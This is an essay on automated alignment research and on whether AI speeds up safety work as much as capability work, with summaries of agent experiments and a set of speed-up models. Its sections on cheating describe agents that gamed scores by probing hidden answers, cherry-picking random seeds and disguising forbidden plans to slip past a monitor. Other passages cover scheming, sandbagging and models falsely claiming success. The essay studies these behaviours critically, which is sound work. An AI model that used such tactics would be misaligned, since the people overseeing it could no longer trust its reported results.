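The experiments mainly used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and covered three failures: political bias, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and a family of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). The trained model failed 5.3% of the time on the unusual sycophancy queries that the agent had kept for testing. Its score on a sycophancy test written by other researchers, where lower is better, fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that the agent's own queries made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

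The agent did less well with Llama-3.1-8B, a similar model from Meta, reducing the rate of sycophantic answers by little more than 2%. Training easily degraded this model's other skills, so the agent used 85% of its training budget for ordinary data to prevent that.

Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with fixed training recipes and with other models. They didn't time a person doing the same job, so their results show that an agent can do this work but not how much time it saves.

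### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment gave agents an open research problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the answers of a less capable one. The less capable model stands in for people, and the more capable one for a future AI system that knows more than they do. The set-up comes from a 2023 paper by Leike, Sutskever and others.

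The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. In a hypothetical case where the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

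Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with about half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague direction to explore, and the agents shared findings and code through a forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Without separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though their result was still almost three times the human baseline.

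The comparison with people is uneven. The human researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions turned their test data into validation data, which developers use to choose between methods. When someone picks the best of many attempts on the same data, part of the winning score is luck.

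Performance on new tasks is therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied the best method, with new settings but otherwise unchanged, to judging whether answers to maths problems and programming tasks were correct. Its PGR was 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, still twice the score of the best human-tuned method on programming. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but left the student worse than its teacher on programming, because it relied on a skill the student lacked there.

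The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up its PGR was 0.78, well below the best method's. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would work on a large model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the idea too crudely, and they tested only one configuration of the scoring step that the method depends on.

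### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which AI model had written each piece of code, and used the fact that some models make more mistakes than others.

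Another trick was to extract the hidden answers from the scoring system. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one of them and submitted again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Some also trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next model.

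Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks resistant to such tricks, but they didn't predict any of the ones the agents used. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder or slightly different questions didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because some of them worked on those questions too.

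Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't explain the 0.97. But they do show that someone has to check how an automated researcher got its result. If checking takes as long as doing the research, the agent saves no time. Wen and colleagues say checking took far less time in this experiment because people could still understand the methods.

### Ten alignment failures

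The August study was broader and had much stricter rules. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in small open models with two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

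For each failure, four AI "librarians" first wrote a survey of published methods. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing how it performed. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

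A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a model's result from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third therefore scored zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on one test alone.

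According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvements were real:

- For each failure, the agents never saw one further test. The top method beat the untrained model on that test in all ten cases.
- A tool called Petri, in which one AI system makes up scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, found less of the behaviour for almost every failure.
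- The methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used.

Success on unseen tests is better evidence than a high score on the original tests, but the unseen tests weren't equally demanding. The one for power seeking involved other games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection involved a new setting in which the model used tools. When agents worked against only one test, their methods didn't generalise, so the result depended on researchers having already built several good tests for each failure.

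The agents mostly refined known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published approach. In one set of sycophancy runs, the agents closed 29% of the gap with a literature survey and 21% without it. This is weak evidence because Chen and colleagues made only one run of each kind, but it suggests that the agents benefited from earlier human research.

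### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and got up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

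Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the checks on general ability, so the human baseline was very easy to beat. An experienced researcher with the same tests and two days to use them might have done much better.

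Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and human researchers look larger than it was. A chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closing 20%. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals, while the agents' figure is the average of their final results over several runs. But according to the summary, the agents' best method for deception was 20% better than the best human proposal.

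The cost comparison is more convincing. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware for the experiments, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore costs about $130, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Even if people had better ideas on average, a laboratory could afford many more attempts by agents.

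Human guidance made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, although vague, varied directions had helped a lot in the April experiment. The literature survey in the August study may already have supplied what human guidance would have added.

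### Cheating and side effects

After the runs, an AI monitor searched the transcripts of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4% of the total, some of which cheated in more than one way. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model because noise might raise its score. In ten, the training data imitated the format of a test, and in eight, the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

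The true rate could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents writing out what they were doing, as when one described resubmission as "just a lottery". Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the evaluation or cherry-pick its results. The low figure also doesn't show that agents had become more honest since April, because the later study had stricter rules and better-protected tests.

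In an appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases. For five of the failures, the instruction-following score fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Anthropic's summary, however, says that the fixes didn't degrade general abilities.

None of these drops was large enough to fail a method, because the tests were small and could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But scores fell in all ten cases, which is hard to attribute to chance, even though several runs used the same model and therefore had the same starting score. Some of the gain in safety probably came from making the models less useful.

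### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of the plan to have each AI system help align its successor. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

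The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Published alignment methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more, so if the result holds up, automated research could greatly reduce the data needed for alignment training.

This result supports only limited conclusions. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri audit score, so the 65% isn't an independent test of its solution. Anthropic's training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten. And the gap between the "weaker" and "stronger" models was tiny, with scores of 156 and 158 on an AI capability index from the research group Epoch AI, so their success is little evidence about whether human-level AI systems could align systems far beyond that level.

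Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a common part of building a capable model.

### Who has checked the results

Each of the three experiments had at least one Anthropic employee as an author, and in the two later ones Anthropic's own models did the research. Anthropic sells those models and has a stake in showing that they can help make AI safe. The published accounts are fairly open about failures, including the null result on Sonnet 4 and the cheating. But no one seems to have independently replicated the results, although the code for all three experiments is public.

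*automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies of automated alignment research at Arcadia Impact, an organisation separate from Anthropic. It argues that researchers may have to automate alignment work to keep pace with AI capabilities, and that people will need tools to inspect the runs and judge whether the results are useful. It also notes that OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have all reported agents going to extraordinary lengths to optimise an objective. Gaming the score is therefore unlikely to be specific to Claude or to Anthropic's experiments.

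### Research without a score

In all three experiments, a computer could score each attempt. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation for the April study, and that the result doesn't mean current models are "general-purpose alignment scientists". Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Without a test, agents can't score their attempts to fix these failures, which may be the ones that matter most in a more capable system.

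Bowkis and colleagues argue that such problems are central to alignment. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about how an AI system will behave in situations too dangerous to test.

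Automation could make matters worse even if the AI doing the research has no hidden aims. If its training rewards work that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. The volume of AI-written research would also leave reviewers less time for each result.

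The argument is mostly theoretical, but Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence from current models. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

People may also be too confident when they combine evidence from several studies, because the studies can share errors. As a made-up example, suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption and would miss it together, that chance rises to about 10%. AI-written studies are especially likely to share errors if copies of one model, or models with similar training, wrote them.

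The August study has this weakness to some extent. Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, ran and judged the Petri audits, and looked for cheating. In reply to the general worry, Chen and colleagues say that fixed tests, not open-ended human judgement, determined whether a method had worked. Fixed tests protect against an agent that merely sounds persuasive, and some of them used simple rules instead of an AI judge. But people still had to decide that the tests measured the right thing.

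The disagreement is about whether progress will carry over from problems that can be scored to those that can't. Anthropic hopes that it will. If agents find much better ways for a weak teacher to train a strong student, people might use those methods to train AI systems for research that people can't easily judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it would be hard to know whether this had worked. A good score on problems that people can check doesn't show how the system performs on the others, and in alignment the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

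AI assistance also complicates the two-date model, which treats alignment as either solved or not. It could bring forward the date on which people *believe* they have solved alignment by more than it brings forward the solution. If they deploy AGI between those two dates because a lot of impressive research has convinced them it is safe, AI assistance has made things worse.

### How much faster would the whole field go?

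None of the experiments measured a speed-up factor for safety research as a whole, meaning how many times faster it goes with AI help than without. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the work that AI can't yet do. Suppose that a share a of researchers' time goes on work with an automatic score, that AI makes this work k times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. If progress needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, one after the other, then

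speed-up factor = 1 / (1 − a + a/k)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scored work takes up 60% of the field's time (a = 60%) and AI makes that work 20 times as fast (k = 20). The whole field would then go about 2.3 times as fast. If the scored work took no time at all, the factor would still be only 2.5. If the remaining work took 50% longer because people had many more results to check, the factor would fall from 2.3 to about 1.6. This calculation doesn't show whether capability research would speed up by more, but that research also has parts that AI can't easily do.

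Finding reliable ways to score more of the work would help much more than making the agents faster. If a were 90% instead of 60%, with k still at 20, the factor would be almost 7. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Cotton-Barratt says designing them is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and can easily imagine AI automating everything else first.

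## Would AI speed up safety as much as it speeds up capabilities?

AI could make safety research several times as fast and still leave it further behind, because the same AI systems also work on capabilities. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI needs A more years of capability research and safety needs B more years of safety research. If AI makes capability research k_C times as fast and safety research k_S times as fast, AGI arrives after A/k_C years and researchers finish the safety work after B/k_S years. Safety therefore comes first when

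k_S / k_C > B / A

Only the ratio of the two speed-up factors affects which date comes first. If the ratio is 1, as in the common speed-up discussed earlier, both dates come sooner but their order stays the same. If safety has more work left than capabilities, it has to speed up by more to finish first. If the factors change over time, the condition applies to their averages up to the arrival of AGI.

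### The work that AI can't do

The bottleneck formula from the last section, known as Amdahl's law, applies to both fields. If AI can do a share f of a field's work and does it m times as fast, the field speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/m).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability research needs three more years at today's pace and safety research needs five. Suppose also that AI can do 95% of capability research and 80% of safety research, and that it works 20 times as fast as people in both. Capability research then goes 10.3 times as fast as it does today, and safety research 4.2 times as fast. AGI arrives in three and a half months, when researchers have done 24% of the safety work. Without AI help, AGI would have arrived in three years, and they would have done 60% of it.

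With the two shares swapped, researchers finish the safety work in about six months, nearly three months before AGI arrives. The next table keeps the original shares and varies how fast AI does its part.

| Speed of AI on its share of the work | Capability speed-up | Safety speed-up | Safety work done when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 times | 1.9 | 1.7 | 53% |
| 5 times | 4.2 | 2.8 | 40% |
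| 20 times | 10.3 | 4.2 | 24% |
| Instant | 20 | 5 | 15% |

If the share of each field's work that AI can do stays fixed, faster AI speeds up safety research but speeds up capability research more. In the last row, only the work that AI can't do takes any time, and that is 20% of safety research but 5% of capability research.

The result is very sensitive to f. If AI could do 90% of capability research instead of 95%, researchers would have done 36% of the safety work by the time AGI arrived, instead of 24%. People mostly have to guess this share, and they could easily be off by five percentage points. If AI does 95% of capability research, it would have to do about 99% of safety research for the safety work to be finished before AGI arrives.

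Bottlenecks of this kind already exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude now produces so much code.

### Capability results are easier to check

Joe Carlsmith wrote two essays in 2025 about using AI for safety research. One of them, *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up capability research, which produces better AI. In the second, people use AI systems they have made safe to help make more capable ones safe. Carlsmith expects disaster if only the first loop can use AI labour, unless the safety problem is fairly easy or people hold capability research back. (He now works at Anthropic, as he mentions in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, but writes in a personal capacity.)

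The second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, looks at why the safety loop might be slower. Carlsmith worries mainly about checking the results of research, so he sorts research by how people judge them. The easiest kind to judge is what he calls "number go up", where a developer changes the training method and a score either improves or doesn't. Capability research includes a lot of this work, and alignment research includes some, such as reducing how often a model games its tests.

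"Normal science" takes more judgement. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was good and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. Carlsmith puts most experimental alignment research in this category, together with parts of capability research. He is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology.

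Carlsmith is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where no experiment or proof can settle a question before someone has to act on the answer. In alignment, this includes identifying new threats, choosing an overall strategy and deciding whether the evidence as a whole justifies deploying a system. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future have the same problem, and people still disagree about most questions in both. He assumes that making superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) safe will take a good deal of conceptual research.

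Bowkis and colleagues also think that fuzzy tasks make up more of alignment research than of capability research. A capability researcher can usually measure the property they want, adjust the training and measure again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will behave badly once people rely on it, and has to infer that from substitutes such as tests on weaker models. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in an aether that carried light, with no good evidence for it, until experiments and relativity made them abandon the idea. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing. Alignment researchers may not be able to find their biggest mistake that way, because it might only show up once a model is deployed.

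Mistakes in the two fields also have different consequences. If an AI assistant's bad advice ruins a training run, the developer loses money and tries again. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capability researchers always have a final, objective check, such as the revenue their AI earns, so capability research may be easier to automate however much effort people put into automating alignment. But revenue is a slow and noisy check. A company can use it to see that its products are improving, but not to work out which of last month's 500 experiments was worth following up.

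Alignment research is also young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train an AI system on and few experts to grade its attempts. Those experts disagree about which existing work is good. Chen and colleagues pointed out that some failures don't have a test yet.

### Assistants that can't be trusted

An AI system that flatters its users or games its tests can waste time in either field, but scheming could harm safety research much more than capabilities research. A system that covertly seeks power has an obvious reason to sabotage research that would expose it, but little reason to sabotage research that would make its successors more capable, at least if it expects them to share its goals.

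Such a system could sabotage the work, or hold back its best ideas and hand in mediocre ones, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. Reviewers who are good at spotting errors would catch some of the sabotage. Sandbagging is harder to catch, because nothing in the work is wrong and the reviewers don't know what the system could have done instead. Carlsmith notes that people's good record of judging science comes mostly from fields where colleagues weren't trying to make the research fail.

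In the bottleneck formula, distrust lowers f for safety. Even if AI can do a task, the task still takes human time if people have to redo or closely examine the result. Some people think f will stay close to zero until a radical advance in alignment, because AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe before then. As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, also think ordinary human researchers can't make that advance, so the world would need a long pause while it found ways to enhance human intelligence.

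Carlsmith thinks there are several ways around the problem. The first AI systems good enough to do alignment research may not scheme, because they might work on limited tasks with short-term goals and so have less reason to scheme. If they do scheme, researchers may be able to detect it and train it away. If that fails, people could still use a scheming system for research whose results they can check thoroughly, though he finds this frightening and wants it to be temporary at most.

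He also wrote in April 2025 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be scheming, but that judgement is now old. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI has since paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The hacking doesn't prove that the models had a hidden long-term goal, but a laboratory whose agents have just attacked outsiders will probably supervise them more closely, which takes time.

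### Work that runs on calendar time

Some safety work takes a certain number of months however clever the people or machines doing it are. A legislature has to debate a law, and governments have to agree on inspections before anyone can inspect. If such a step takes d years and has to come before AGI, safety is late whenever

A / k_C < d

and speeding up the rest of safety research makes no difference. In the example above, a six-month consultation fits easily into the three years before AGI at today's pace. It doesn't fit into three and a half months.

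*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the slowness of institutions as one reason why rapid acceleration would be more dangerous than gradual progress. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures could fall behind, and people would have less time to put safeguards in place. But slow institutions can also hold back capabilities. The paper cites a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An estimate that allows for institutions slowing safety should also allow for them slowing AGI.

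Google DeepMind's plan for technical safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that capabilities won't make a large jump as developers scale up their systems in the usual way. If that's right, researchers can test their methods as capabilities improve and find out which assumptions no longer hold. The plan only has to work for improvements people can already foresee, not for arbitrarily capable AI.

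But the paper makes no such assumption about progress per calendar year, because AI may greatly accelerate capability research. It therefore calls for an "anytime" approach that can respond to early signs of acceleration. Small steps in capability help safety researchers only if each step lasts long enough for them to learn from it. If a new generation of models appeared every month and a safety method took three months to test, researchers would always have results for models three generations old.

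### Why safety might keep up

A lot of alignment research is ordinary software and machine-learning engineering. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many alignment tasks involve writing and debugging complex code, using computing power and finding good training data. A coding agent built for capability research can do this work for a safety researcher without modification.

AI labour may even speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Carlsmith says safety experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, so safety researchers could make better use of AI labour if it becomes plentiful while chips stay scarce. This advantage would shrink if they had to repeat the early, compute-intensive stages of training many times, for instance to find out whether those stages cause scheming.

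Capability research could also meet bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If progress needs both ideas and experiments, a million AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments. Nobody knows how serious this shortage would be, and the one attempt Cunningham and colleagues cite to measure how well labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

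They also expect AI to speed up capability research much more where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, than in designing new kinds of model. Some of the easy gains have a low limit. If code uses a chip at 50% of its potential, AI can at most double its efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts of research AI hasn't sped up, so the acceleration might be temporary.

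Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at raising benchmark scores without becoming much better at messy work that is hard to check. AGI, as defined here, needs broad capabilities, so the share f for capability research should cover all the work still needed to reach AGI. That share may be well below the share for research that improves benchmark scores. Narrow progress could still lead to broad capabilities, for example if a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way of learning.

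### Can AI do the checking too?

If checking slows safety work down, AI might help with that too. Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, two AI systems might argue for opposite answers while a person decides which argument is better, or an AI system might split a long piece of research into parts small enough for people to check.

Carlsmith is optimistic largely because researchers can test these methods by experiment. For example, they could test whether physicists from other fields can use an AI system to reach recent results in string theory that the system hasn't seen. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure how many more of the mistakes people find with AI help. AI agents could run a huge number of such experiments. He therefore thinks people should automate experimental alignment research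 first and use it to work out how to trust AI with conceptual research.

If that works, f for safety starts low and rises, and what matters most is whether it rises before AGI arrives. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how far scalable oversight can go. He doubts that a crowd of untrained people could judge new work in string theory, even if the task were cleverly divided among them. Experts might be just as unable to judge research from a system that knows much more than they do. But he says the first task is easier, because AI only has to match the best human alignment researchers, and people can already judge some of their work.

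Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful because they think existing oversight methods have no good way to combine many pieces of evidence that might share the same error.

Commercial pressure should help somewhat. Companies want AI that can plan a business strategy or look for a cancer treatment, and those results are also hard to check. Carlsmith expects companies to spend heavily on finding ways to check them. But during a rapid acceleration, developers might put nearly all their AI labour into capability research and turn to biology late. Alignment researchers would then have little time left to use any solutions they could borrow from that work.

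### Moving computing power to safety

Developers can also choose to give safety research more of their AI labour. According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. In the AI-driven part of that research, safety's share of the computing power was about 12%.

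If the AI-driven part is included in the total, the share of computing that AI drives is about twice as large for safety as for Anthropic's research in general. This is slight evidence that safety research is at least as ready to use AI labour as research in general. It could equally mean that most of the other computing power goes to large training runs, which AI agents don't drive. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's warning that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips. Ghaffary describes the same figures as the share of computing used for safety monitoring, not safety research, which would make them even less informative about research speed.

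The bottleneck formula suggests that more computing power alone wouldn't do much for safety. In this version of the example, safety starts with 6% of the computing power, and m, the speed of AI on its share of the work, is proportional to the computing power a field gets. Doubling safety's share to 12% raises the safety work done by the time AGI arrives from 24% to only 27%, because the remaining human work still limits the speed. If the developer instead moves half of capability research's computing power to safety, the figure rises to 43%, mostly because AGI arrives in about five months instead of three and a half.

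### How much of AI research does AI do now?

Anthropic measures automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude worked at this level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large portions under close human direction, but none of the work reached AL5.

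These figures are shares of work, not speed-up factors. If the shares match the time people used to spend, and Claude did its 26% instantly with nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people have to supervise it. The 26% also covers AI research as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether safety or capabilities gained more.

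Most estimates of how much AI has sped up work come from surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and another in which Anthropic staff said about four times. METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also points out that research could speed up substantially long before AI does all of it.

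### Is capability research already running away?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether capability research has reached self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. They trace how better algorithms make AI more capable, how more capable AI adds to research effort, and how that added effort improves algorithms further. The acceleration is self-sustaining if this further improvement is larger than the original one.

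In their calibration, a 10% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 0.6 points. Historically, a 10% increase in research effort has improved efficiency by roughly 10%. So the loop sustains itself if a 0.6-point gain in capability increases research effort by 10%, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point, which is a fourfold speed-up spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. They think the fourfold figure, which Anthropic staff reported, is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

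If Cunningham and colleagues are right, the feedback loop in capability research isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. That doesn't put safety ahead, because capability research can still become several times faster without a self-sustaining acceleration, and developers keep adding chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate a gain per point for safety research.

### Agents on open-ended questions

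In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do research that can't be scored automatically. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

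Two papers is a tiny sample, and authors who have spent months on one answer may undervalue a different approach. Still, the result is consistent with the Anthropic experiments, in which agents did very well when a program could score each attempt. The important distinction may therefore be between research that a program can score and research that it can't, and both fields include some of each. If so, safety lags behind capabilities only to the extent that more of its remaining work can't be scored. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. give good reasons to expect such a difference, but neither estimates its size.

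### Putting both speed-ups on one scale

None of these studies measures the two speed-ups on a common scale. Researchers could do so by extending the method of Kirgis and colleagues. They would collect pairs of unpublished projects, one on safety and one on capabilities, that had taken people about the same time. They would then give both projects to the same AI systems with the same budget, and to teams that combine people and AI. The measured time would have to include checking that the result is right, since slow checking can cancel out the time AI saves elsewhere.

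Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how much each field speeds up per point of capability. If each point made capability research 9% faster and safety research 6% faster (invented numbers), the gains would compound over 16 points to make capability research 4.0 times as fast and safety research 2.5 times as fast. A single early measurement could easily miss the difference between 6% and 9%.

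AI companies have most of the data needed to answer this question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up its own development, and that doing so takes evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials in which teams get different amounts of labour and computing power. Because these trials are expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A company could put the same questions to its safety and capability managers, although the answers would have the usual weaknesses of surveys.

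The hardest part of comparing the two speedups would be deciding what counts as a unit of safety progress. Capability researchers can measure how much less computing power they need to reach a given level of performance. Safety researchers can measure failure rates on known problems, but a study limited to those would make safety progress look faster than it is, because it would cover the part of the field that AI speeds up most. The study would also have to weight each kind of task by how much of it remains to be done before AGI. If AI agents finish the engineering first, a growing share of the remaining safety work will be work that nobody knows how to measure.

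## Does safety work change when AGI arrives?

Safety research can make AGI arrive sooner if capability researchers or customers find a use for its results, an effect called a spillover. Safety research can also speed up AGI by solving a problem that was holding a developer back, or delay it by exposing a problem that makes a developer stop.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known candidate for a large spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. People pick the better of two answers from a language model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed RLHF partly for safety, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define in a formula.

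RLHF, a form of safety training, also made models more useful and improved the capabilities of larger ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which RLHF lowered some test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

Participants on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, have discussed whether RLHF research brought AGI nearer. One argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. They guessed that ChatGPT's release advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

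A researcher who had worked on RLHF replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to use, the underlying model had improved, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. The researcher thought training on examples of good conversations would have had nearly the same effect as RLHF, and that someone would have developed RLHF before long anyway.

The closest thing to a test was a comparison between two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which was trained on answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The researcher had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, but OpenAI may also have changed other things, including the training data. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT and apparently had not been trained with RLHF. The lack of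 RLHF was a guess, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

The two sides' estimates were closer than their arguments suggest. The researcher guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks nearer, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. These estimates cover the whole product, so the share due to RLHF is smaller. To judge whether RLHF was worth it, we would also need to know how much it advanced safety research. Bringing AGI four weeks nearer would be well worth it for a year of safety progress, but not for two weeks of it.

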